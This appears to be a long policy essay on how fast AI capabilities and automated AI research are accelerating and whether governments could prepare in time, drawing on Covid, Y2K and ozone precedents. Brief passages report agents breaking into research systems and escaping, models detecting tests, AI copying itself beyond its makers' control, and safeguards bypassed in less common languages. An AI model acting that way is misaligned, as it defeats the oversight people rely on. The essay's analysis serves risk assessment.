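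The latest figures are rough because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the best models. Cotra (2026) points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from about 5 to 66 hours. METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

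The top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of tests into one scale, had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous high and ahead of the trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures by April. It attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new method like that can cause a one-time increase in the pace of progress.

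Progress could keep accelerating if models took over the research that produces better models. Three leading companies give quite different accounts of how far this has gone. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated in November that its agents had completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23 per cent in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for the systems that run finished models.

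Two months earlier, in its first *Research acceleration* (2026) report, OpenAI had counted 3.1 days of agents' work for every day of human work in its research organisation. But people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and agents had done very little high-level planning. OpenAI expects that as agents take over more of the work, progress will depend increasingly on the parts they are worst at.

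*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a Google safety report published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of Google DeepMind's AI research. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes, the technology site Decrypt reported. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International. His remark is weaker evidence than the formal assessment, but it is more recent.

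Anthropic shows the largest speed-up. METR staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, interviewing employees and examining internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports their guess that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. The public evidence for this is limited. When METR included models from all developers, the estimated speed-up was only 1.4 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

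If the estimate is right, individual researchers must be working much more than twice as fast, as *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) Models improve through better algorithms and more computing power. If the speedup comes from algorithms alone, they have to improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In the simplest model, the two matter equally and progress is proportional to the square root of each. Researchers would then have to work four to nine times as fast to make up for experiments that had not sped up. Easy discoveries also run out sooner, which brings Cotra's estimate of the researchers' speedup to roughly tenfold.

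Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about twelvefold, but this is weak confirmation because people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a survey by METR (2026), the typical respondent thought AI tools had tripled their speed but had raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2, and METR suspected that even the lower figures were too high. A separate review by METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in an earlier risk report.

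### Whether judgement is lagging

Researchers also have to decide which experiments are worth running. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models do this on eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent did the programming. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best human expert on each problem (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

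By this measure of efficiency, the leading models have doubled their performance about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Their final scores on the same problems still double only about every 14.6 months, so the recent speedup seems to come from reaching good answers with much less computation.

AI models do worse when nobody can write down a rule for scoring the work. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 per cent of the time. Guessing would score 50 per cent, and another researcher would score an estimated 77 per cent. Kapoor and colleagues expect this gap to persist. Companies train models largely by rewarding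 answers that a computer can check, and nobody can quickly check whether a research direction was wise.

The writer Ramez Naam thinks the best-known charts are misleading even about ordinary technical work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections from METR's trend with OpenAI's and Google's records of how agents perform on their researchers' real tasks. Naam estimates that OpenAI's agents complete tasks of about 12 minutes 80 per cent of the time, while one projection for September 2026 gives 26.7 hours, which is 133 times as long. The gap falls to 33-fold when Naam matches the projection to the models OpenAI was using.

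Some of this gap may arise because researchers give agents harder work as the agents improve, and some of that work may be impossible. Naam's figures also include little from Anthropic, which could be further ahead. Still, the figures are a good reason not to assume that a model with a 12-hour score can replace an employee for a day and a half.

### What forecasters expect, and how they have done

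*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known forecast of fast progress. In its scenario, AI takes over all the programming at a leading company and then reaches superintelligence in 2027. The forecasters considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their medians, the dates by which they gave even odds, were somewhat later.

In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in the scenario's first year had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, which would put the final climb to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. By July, Lifland and Kokotajlo thought 75 per cent was closer.

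The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, forecasts when AI will be worth more to a leading company than all its human programmers. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median forecast moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first quarter. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that the project's dates barely changed in August.

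Within a week of METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in early November, the project revised its forecasts much more sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks, a level close to superintelligence, before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. Nextgov/FCW reported the same month that another forecasting group, Sentinel, had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

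Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model had given a less than 4 per cent chance of a speed-up as large as the one METR's figures imply. The authors were right to reconsider after such a large miss, but it also makes the model a weak basis for a new date. METR's assessment, which influenced them most, depends on evidence the public cannot see.

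Other forecasters have been wrong in both directions. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonable arguments that AI would be handling eight-hour software tasks by August of that year. GPT-5, released that month, could handle tasks of about three hours. In January 2026 Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year, and by March she thought it was much too low. Errors of a year or two are small for technology forecasting, but under the shortest of these forecasts institutions have only a year or two.

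### How far AI moves while a government makes a law

If an ability doubles every *d* months and a law takes *L* months to make, the ability grows by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*) in the meantime. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act, a broad law on AI, in April 2021, and it entered into force about 40 months later, in August 2024. At METR's recent doubling time of four months, a 12-hour time horizon would double ten times in that period, growing 1,024-fold to about six years of full-time work.

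The result depends heavily on which doubling time one uses:

| Measure | Doubling time | Growth in 40 months |
|---|---|---|
| TasteVal, efficiency with computing power | 3 months | about 10,000-fold |
| METR time horizon, recent | 4 months | about 1,000-fold |
| METR time horizon, long-run average up to 2025 | 7 months | about 50-fold |
| TasteVal, final score | 14.6 months | about 7-fold |

Recent history roughly matches the second row. In the 39 months between the releases of ChatGPT and Opus 4.6, the time horizon rose from 30 seconds to 12 hours, a 1,440-fold increase.

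None of these figures measures risk, partly because equal multiples of task length are not equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly harder for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

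The danger depends on what a model can do, who can use it and how good the defences are. A small improvement could be enough to get an attacker into a bank's computers, while a model that can write programs a thousand times longer does not bring a terrorist a thousand times closer to a working virus. Governments also sometimes move faster than the EU did, and a law can let a regulator update the technical rules without going back to parliament.

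The calculation does show how old the evidence behind a law can be by the time the law takes effect. The Commission drafted its proposal a year and a half before ChatGPT was released.

### Gradual and sudden progress

Progress can be fast without being sudden. If an ability doubles every four months, a regulator can plot its growth and plan for the next doubling. Progress becomes sudden when the doubling time keeps shrinking, as it might if each model did more to speed up work on the next.

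Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 20 per cent less time than the last. On paper, the ability would become infinite within 4 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 20 months, half as long as the AI Act took. With a constant doubling time, the same 20 months would bring five doublings, or 32-fold growth. Real systems would reach limits long before their ability became infinite, but the two curves look much alike in the early months. After four doublings, the accelerating one is only about four months ahead.

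Cotra thinks Anthropic's speed-up could compound in this way, and that a naive extrapolation would bring superintelligence within a year. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that some economic models also predict many years of progress within months. The main reason to doubt this is that research has bottlenecks. If AI did nine tenths of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go ten times faster and then stop accelerating. Limited computing power could stop the acceleration sooner, because new data centres take time to build no matter who designs the experiments.

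#### Whether warning shots will come

Gradual progress makes warning shots fairly likely. Many companies would be using models capable enough to cause trouble but not to hide it or do irreparable damage, and institutions would have months or years to respond to each failure. But people get used to things. In *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it was struck by "how much daily life just kept going" when computers became able to pass for human in conversation, a milestone people had discussed for decades.

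Sudden progress leaves fewer chances for a visible failure. The last fairly harmless model and the first very dangerous one might be only weeks apart, and both might be deployed only internally, where outsiders would not see them fail. Warnings could still come before the acceleration. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was one, and OpenAI's response is evidence of what such a warning achieves.

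On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research systems, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used for training. It also paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. So a company can react to a warning in days, far faster than a legislature can.

In August OpenAI put further restrictions on Astra, its most capable model, because of what it might be able to do in a cyberattack. OpenAI reports that the computing power going to Astra-class models in the training work it analysed fell by 59 per cent over the following week, but that increases for other models made up about 85 per cent of the reduction. The restrictions changed which models researchers worked on much more than how much work they did. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for companies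 to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

Measurements can serve as warnings, as accidents do. Cotra considers METR's findings at Anthropic much more important news about AI risk than the Hugging Face attack, although what METR found had harmed nobody and broken nothing. If progress is sudden, measurements like these may be the only warning that comes early enough to act on. They are also easier to keep secret than a break-in at another company. Anthropic said it had removed details that could speed up other AI developers, and the better a measurement explains an acceleration, the more likely it is to contain such details.

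### What would settle the matter

Several observations in the next year or two would narrow the disagreement.

- **The pace at other companies.** If the Epoch index starts climbing at twice its old rate for OpenAI's and Google's models too, the Anthropic result is unlikely to be a quirk of one company's measurements. If the rise returns to about 14 points a year, the acceleration was probably temporary.
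- **Reliability on real work.** Naam's objection would lose most of its force if the tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80 per cent of the time went from minutes to days. It would grow stronger if benchmark scores kept soaring and those tasks stayed short.
- **Judgement.** METR's staff might start using tests that AI designed, or models might match researchers' 77 per cent agreement on safety proposals. People who expect open-ended work to lag would then have to explain what was left.
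- **The price of computing power.** Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, expects it to rise if algorithms are improving quickly relative to the supply of chips, because each chip then does more valuable work. Outsiders can watch this without a company's permission.

The AI Futures Project's November forecast will have failed if leading companies still depend on their human researchers at the end of 2027. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Missing both dates would not show that institutions have twenty years, since automated AI research could arrive two years later than forecast and still leave them less time than the EU took with the AI Act.

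## What earlier hazards show about preparing in time

Extra years help only if institutions use them well. Pessimists expect that institutions working at their normal pace will not be ready for superintelligence in time, and earlier hazards offer evidence on both sides. British governments planned for a pandemic for fifteen years and were still unprepared for Covid-19. But engineers repaired the most important computers in time for the year 2000, and while most of the ozone layer remained, governments agreed to stop the manufacture of chemicals that were destroying it.

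### Covid-19 and the wrong plan

An influenza pandemic topped the UK government's risk register from 2008 to 2020. In 2019, people in Britain and abroad widely believed the country was among the best prepared in the world. *Module 1 report* (Baroness Hallett, 2024), the first from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, concluded that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic".

The government's 2019 risk assessment contained two scenarios for human infectious disease. Pandemic flu killed 820,000 people in Britain in one, and a new disease other than flu killed 200 in the other. Officials based the second scenario on SARS, a coronavirus that infected about 8,100 people worldwide in 2002 and 2003. Few people caught SARS without showing symptoms, so health workers could stop an outbreak by finding and isolating the sick and their contacts. Covid was also a coronavirus, but many people who had it felt well,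 and it spread around the world as flu does. Nobody had planned to trace and isolate people on that scale.

The 2011 flu plan also assumed an enormous death toll. It aimed to "cope with" as many as 315,000 extra deaths in fifteen weeks and included little about preventing them. Official figures put UK deaths involving Covid at about 226,000 by June 2023, so the plan had not underestimated how bad a pandemic could be. But when ministers faced the prospect of deaths on that scale, they abandoned the plan and ordered a lockdown. Nobody had worked out when to impose one, and the Treasury had no plan for supporting an economy in which most people had to stay at home.

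Hallett thinks Covid could have been foreseen, because two dangerous coronaviruses had already appeared since 2002. Some witnesses told the inquiry that nobody could have foreseen it. Mark Walport, then the government's chief scientific adviser, had also warned about the planning. He wrote to the prime minister in 2013 that the national risk assessment did too little to encourage prevention, and he repeated the point to officials twice in 2014. Officials noted in November 2018, and again a year later, that the 2011 plan needed a "refresh".

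Hallett accepts that nobody could reasonably expect a country to be fully ready for an unknown disease of this size, and that false alarms are expensive. The official who ran the risk assessment unit said it lacked the capacity to develop several pandemic scenarios.

This failure supports a worry about unquestioned assumptions, rather than the usual one about pace. Fifteen years was long enough to write a better plan, but too few people with any power questioned the assumptions in the old one. A government could make the same mistake with AI by planning for chatbots that give bad advice and for a superintelligence that escapes, but not for ordinary agents that get loose in thousands of company networks.

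### What a high readiness score was worth

In October 2019, about two months before doctors in Wuhan noticed the first cluster of Covid cases, three organisations published the Global Health Security (GHS) Index. It scored 195 countries on how well they could prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States came first with 83.5 out of 100 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9, while the average was just over 40, according to CIDRAP's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index notes wide readiness gaps*. The organisations warned that no country was fully prepared. Even the United States, which got full marks for emergency planning, scored zero for practising its plans, according to GHS Index's *United States*.

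If a readiness score works, countries with higher scores should have fewer deaths, so the correlation between scores and deaths should be negative (−1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none). *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, which covered deaths up to July 2020, instead found a weak positive correlation of 0.31. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that in the major EU countries and the UK the correlation turned negative, going from 0.52 early in the pandemic to −0.55 by July 2021.

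The early comparisons were unfair to well-prepared countries because these countries tend to have older populations, for whom Covid was far more dangerous, and to count their dead more completely. Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024), in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, estimate that high-income countries recorded about 75 per cent of their Covid deaths up to the end of 2021, and sub-Saharan Africa about 9 per cent. After they corrected for both problems, a 10 per cent higher preparedness score was associated with about 10 per cent fewer deaths in the first 300 days, although the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from zero to about 20 per cent, so there may have been no effect.

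Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, had earlier made similar corrections for 183 countries. They divided each country's excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times, by the number of people who would have died there if Covid had killed every age group at the American rate. The correlation with the index was 0.11 before this adjustment for age and −0.39 after it. A correlation of −0.39 means the score accounts for about 15 per cent of the variation between countries.

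That result is useful but modest, and it may be unreliable. It disappeared when the researchers used estimates of excess deaths from the World Health Organization or The Economist. Their main analysis also used scores from 2021, after the pandemic had begun. Some of the researchers worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helped make the index.

Boyd, Baker and Wilson, in *The Global Health Security Index*, avoided the timing problem by using the 2019 scores. After allowing for national income and corruption, they found that a non-island country with 100 excess deaths per 100,000 people could expect about 27 fewer if its score were ten points higher. Among islands, the score made no difference. They averaged 59 excess deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 193 elsewhere, probably because many of them could close their borders.

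*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) compared 177 countries and found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Countries where people trusted each other more tended to have lower infection rates. If trust was the cause, raising it everywhere to at least Denmark's level might have prevented about 40 per cent of infections. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that the link between preparedness scores and deaths in 59 countries mostly disappeared when it looked at richer and poorer countries separately.

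The index probably measured something that saved lives, but much of that something may have been wealth and competent government. In the 2023 study by Ledesma and colleagues, general government effectiveness correlated with deaths at −0.60, much more strongly than the index as a whole.

Anyone who scores countries' readiness for AI with indicators like those Gandhi and colleagues propose will face the same difficulties. A country with good incident reporting will seem to have more AI accidents than one that doesn't look for them. A score can also leave out whatever turns out to matter most, as the GHS Index left out the advantage of being an island. A country might have excellent defences against AI-aided cyberattacks and still have no way to stop a small group from using AI to seize power, so an average of its scores on the two would mean little.

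Finding out how well the GHS Index worked also took years and a disaster that struck nearly every country. Exercises are a safer way to test an AI preparedness score than waiting for a disaster, although countries that scored well for practising their plans did not have clearly fewer Covid deaths.

### Two hazards that people dealt with in time

To save memory, many early programs stored only the last two digits of a year. A computer that read "00" as 1900 instead of 2000 might miscalculate a pension or reject a valid credit card. Programmers had known about the problem for decades, but most organisations started serious repairs only in the second half of the 1990s. They still fixed nearly all their essential systems in time. The worldwide cost is usually estimated at hundreds of billions of dollars.

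The year 2000 deadline helped a great deal because managers knew it was certain to arrive. Programmers also knew what to look for and how to repair it, by storing years as four digits or telling the software to treat low two-digit numbers as years from 2000 onward. Each organisation was responsible for its own computers, and governments checked on the most important ones. In 1998 the United States passed a law giving companies some protection from lawsuits if they shared information about their repairs.

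The threat to the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light, had no such deadline. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the layer. British scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments adopted the Montreal Protocol. The treaty at first required countries only to halve CFC production, but governments tightened it as evidence accumulated, and every country eventually joined.

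Scientists could measure CFCs in the air, and fairly few companies made them. Chemical firms could profit from developing substitutes for most uses. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and rich countries later set up a fund to help poorer ones switch.

Advanced AI has only some of these advantages:

| What helped | Year 2000 repairs | Ozone layer | Advanced AI |
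|---|---|---|---|
| A known date | Yes | No | No, and forecasts differ by years or decades |
| A measurable cause | Two-digit dates in software | CFCs in the air | Partly: chips and computing power, but not a model's aims |
| A substitute | Corrected software | Other chemicals | Partly: narrow AI for particular jobs |
| Agreed responsibility | Each organisation, for its own systems | CFC makers and the treaty's members | Disputed between companies and governments |

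Governments acted to protect the ozone layer even though the danger had no set date, which makes it the more encouraging precedent for AI. Chips are also a little like CFCs in that a few companies control their supply. The main difference is that people would have to give up more with AI. A refrigerator works about as well with another coolant, but a tool that only drives cars is a poor replacement for an AI that might do most of the world's research. The year 2000 repairs are an even looser comparison, because a bank could remove most of its own risk by fixing its own computers, while a careful AI company remains exposed to what a careless one builds.

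The ozone treaty came thirteen years after the first scientific warning, which was soon enough because the damage built up gradually. If the shorter AI forecasts are right, a government that began preparing today and moved at the same pace would finish about a decade too late.

### Why successful preparation looks like a false alarm

When little went wrong on 1 January 2000, many people decided that the danger had been exaggerated and the money wasted. This is the preparedness paradox, in which preparing well enough to prevent a disaster makes the preparations look unnecessary.

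Critics of the repairs had a serious argument, because Italy, Russia and South Korea had reportedly done much less than the United States or Britain and also had few problems. Defenders replied that some of these countries depended less on computers, and that all of them benefited from software that suppliers had already corrected for customers elsewhere. They also pointed to the faults that engineers had fixed, and to a few that engineers had missed. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women because of the date problem, and more than 150 of them received wrong Down's syndrome test results.

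Both sides were probably partly right. Banks and power companies could not safely wait to see what broke. But a small firm with an old accounting program could often have repaired it after it failed, and some of the money spent on such systems was probably wasted.

The paradox makes it hard to keep paying for preparation, since voters see the cost but not the disaster it prevents. It already affects computer security. In November 2026 banks reportedly blamed visible outages on rushed software fixes, while any break-ins those fixes had prevented went unseen. Real false alarms make the problem worse because, Hallett warns, they breed cynicism about later and more serious threats.

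The paradox also gives bad forecasters an excuse, because they can claim that the warning prevented the disaster. The absence of a disaster therefore doesn't show whether the preparations were necessary. That takes evidence from before the event or from places that did not prepare. The ozone treaty has good evidence of this kind, because scientists measured the chemicals building up in the air and then declining after production fell. If no terrorist uses AI to make a virus in the next five years, somebody will have to show that the precautions helped. Records of blocked requests and of what models could do in tests without safeguards would be much better evidence than the absence of an attack.

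### What Chatham House learned from three crises

Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, has studied Covid, the 2008 financial crisis and WannaCry for lessons about AI. WannaCry was a malicious program that locked computers around the world in 2017, including many in British hospitals. The institute's main finding is that crises usually make governments use existing ways of governing and seldom produce new ones, so governments need to develop treaties and emergency procedures beforehand.

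Chatham House's best example comes from the Montreal Protocol. Some of the chemicals that replaced CFCs turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. An American-led draft for phasing them down was ready years before countries were willing to adopt it. When they were willing, in 2016, they could agree much faster than if they had started from nothing. Chatham House recommends similar drafts for AI, with the main obligations already settled and separate parts that governments can choose from to suit the crisis. Countries could help write such a draft without promising to sign it, and could leave the hardest arguments about enforcement and sovereignty until later.

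Chatham House takes something different from each crisis:

- **WannaCry** showed the value of direct contact between technical experts in different countries, who could work together when diplomats were slower or on bad terms.
- **The financial crisis** showed the value of investigating what went wrong. Investigators uncovered mortgage fraud and weaknesses in the banking system, which strengthened the case for reform.
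- **Covid** showed what happens without agreed facts. Uncertainty about where the virus came from fed conspiracy theories and political division, and made later cooperation harder.

Private companies hold most of the facts about AI, so Chatham House wants them to set up emergency lines to governments now and build in ways to shut their systems down. It also wants AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, to have a formal role in emergencies. Governments would get temporary powers that take effect under conditions set in advance, and courts could check how they use them.

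This is sensible, but a ready plan is only useful if it fits the crisis. Britain had a pandemic plan in 2020 and dropped it almost at once. Drafts with interchangeable parts should reduce the risk of a poor fit, though someone still has to anticipate roughly the right crisis. Chatham House also concedes that using a draft depends on political will at the time, and most of its advice assumes that society will survive the crisis and be able to govern better afterwards.

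### Hazards that cannot outthink people

People who fear superintelligence can fairly object that success against viruses, the Y2K date fault and CFCs is weak evidence that society could handle an opponent that plans. Unlike those hazards, a superintelligence could learn which signs would trigger an emergency response and avoid showing them until it was too late.

Some of these hazards involved people with their own goals, such as criminals and hostile states who study their victims' defences, and bankers who looked for ways around the rules before 2008. But those people were no cleverer than the people trying to stop them, and they made mistakes. A security researcher greatly slowed WannaCry by registering a web address he found in its code. A superintelligence can't be counted on to make a mistake like that, so these cases give little reason for confidence that people could control one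 that had already turned against them.

The Montreal Protocol is more relevant to preventing superintelligence. The governments that agreed it had to persuade companies and other governments, and anyone who wants to stop superintelligence from being built would have to do the same. They would be bargaining with people, however intelligent the machine might have become.

A good reply to the objection is that most AI emergencies short of superintelligence would look much like older ones. An AI-designed virus would still need tests, masks and vaccines, and a hospital whose computers an AI had attacked would still need working backups. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) examined what governments would need to be able to do in a range of AI crises and how much of it existing arrangements could cover. They judged that existing institutions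 could partly deal with AI-aided biological attacks and cyberattacks, but were less hopeful about loss of control and concentration of power. These results are tentative because the researchers had rated only 13 of the 65 abilities on their list, each at most twice.

The reply is therefore strongest for attacks, where a person has to use the AI. It is weaker for loss of control, even with systems well below superintelligence, because models can already sometimes detect when they are being tested. In July 2026 OpenAI could respond to its escaped agents by shutting down a service, much as a company would after an ordinary break-in. Shutting down a service may not work against agents that have copied themselves to computers outside their makers' control.

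Partial preparation may also help less in such cases. In some of the loss-of-control scenarios that Mengesha and colleagues studied, 12 of the 13 abilities they rated were indispensable, and lacking any one of those 12 could make the whole response fail. In their biological scenarios, few abilities were indispensable, so a government might manage with several missing.

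## Whether governments have the knowledge, powers and plans to act

If one missing ability can make the response to an escaped AI fail, it matters which abilities each government lacks. The United States has forced a company to withdraw its best models, but it spends very little on finding out which models are dangerous. Britain spends much more on testing but has no law that would let its testers act on what they find. The European Union has such a law but only a fairly small staff to apply it.

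### What governments can find out

Governments know less about the most capable models than the companies that build them do. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), whose 40 members include scientists from the United States, China and Russia, reported in July that companies largely design the safety tests for their own models. Laws require some disclosures, but government experts mostly see the results that developers choose to share. Medicines and aircraft have to pass rigorous independent checks, whereas the panel concluded that assurance of AI safety "largely depends on developer goodwill".

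Better access would be of limited help because the tests are weak. A model's training data may have included the answers. Leading models get nearly full marks on a growing number of tests, so those tests can't distinguish a very capable model from an even better one. Researchers can look for signs of dishonesty in a model's internal activity, but to do this, outside testers would need deeper access than they have now. The panel also counted more than 40 kinds of governance instrument, from binding laws to company pledges, and found that few come with any measure of whether they work.

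The International AI Safety Report 2026 reached similar conclusions, but the two reports are not independent. Yoshua Bengio led it and also co-chairs the UN panel, which cites it for the point about goodwill. In Bengio's summary, quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), AI is outpacing "both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt". The panel's claim that most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to keep up rests on a 2024 article, so it is weak evidence about the few governments that have been hiring such staff since then.

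Most countries are much further behind. The panel cites UN figures showing that 118 countries, mainly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions of AI governance. In November it published a more encouraging brief, which found, according to UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, that a country can build useful expertise without developing frontier models, for instance by writing tests with native speakers of its own languages. Such tests matter because people can bypass some models' safeguards more easily in less widely used languages. Even with this expertise, a government would not know what an unreleased model in California can do.

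#### The American, British and European testers

The US government's main testing body is a small centre in the Commerce Department, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The Biden administration called it the AI Safety Institute, and it later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). OpenAI reported in November that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. At that rate, CAISSI's whole budget would cover the AI use of about 17 OpenAI researchers for a working year.

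In June the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill that would give the centre a permanent legal basis and authorise $20 million a year. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called that sum insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the proposal, saying nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a memo published by the Federation of American Scientists, estimates that a properly equipped centre would need $67–155 million a year, plus $155–275 million to set up. The current budget is about a seventh of even the lowest annual estimate.

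The centre has also lacked steady leadership. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). The head of the centre's parent agency has been filling in. By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems performed, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

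In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. Critics fear that officials there will soften findings the industry dislikes, while others hope that being closer to the president will bring the centre more money and influence. The centre publishes so little that outsiders can't easily tell who is right.

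The centre is still working. In October its partner, the company Scale AI, published DualChem, a test meant to help government agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) calls it the partnership's first benchmark. OpenAI has urged policymakers to increase the centre's funding.

Britain's AI Security Institute has about eight times CAISSI's annual budget and more than 100 technical staff, including former OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees. It tests the most powerful models before release. In October the government promised it another £120 million, and £100 million for a national AI Biosecurity Lab, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. A month earlier, the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that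 Leung would also advise the government's AI Taskforce on security, which should help the institute's findings reach ministers.

The AI Security Institute has produced knowledge that governments could not have got by waiting for companies' reports. In one study, it found that recent open-weight models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. A government that hopes to fix its hospitals' software after a dangerous closed model appears, but before anyone can download an equivalent, now knows it has less time.

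The European Commission's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, including lawyers and economists. It depends less on developers' goodwill, because the EU's AI Act requires them to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training has used, or will use, more than 10²⁵ FLOP. That threshold is ten times the limit in MIRI's proposed treaty. The duty covers models meant for the European market, so a company could avoid reporting a model it planned to use only internally.

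American states have begun to ask about internal use. California requires large developers to send officials summaries of any assessments they have made of catastrophic risk from such use. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue that duties of this kind give companies a reason to make fewer or less thorough assessments, because companies have to report only the assessments they make and no rule sets a minimum standard for them. Some state laws also restrict what officials may pass on, so a worrying report could reach an office in Illinois and never get to the federal agencies that handle national security.

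### Whether governments can stop a dangerous model

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what companies may supply to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They did not return until 1 July. An executive order that month had called only for a "voluntary framework" in which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concluded that the United States now had a licensing system in practice.

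Governments often struggle to get a dangerous product off the market, but the Commerce Department managed it with two flagship products of one of the world's leading AI companies, without waiting for a new law. This impressive use of power is evidence that governments are not helpless against AI companies.

It is much weaker evidence of preparedness. Export controls exist to keep technology away from foreign rivals, so they contain no general safety standard that a developer could check its model against before release. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the voluntary framework, according to The Information. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether officials had applied a consistent test in June or improvised. Officials who can block a model without publishing their reasons can also use that power to reward friends and punish critics, which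 is one way power can become concentrated.

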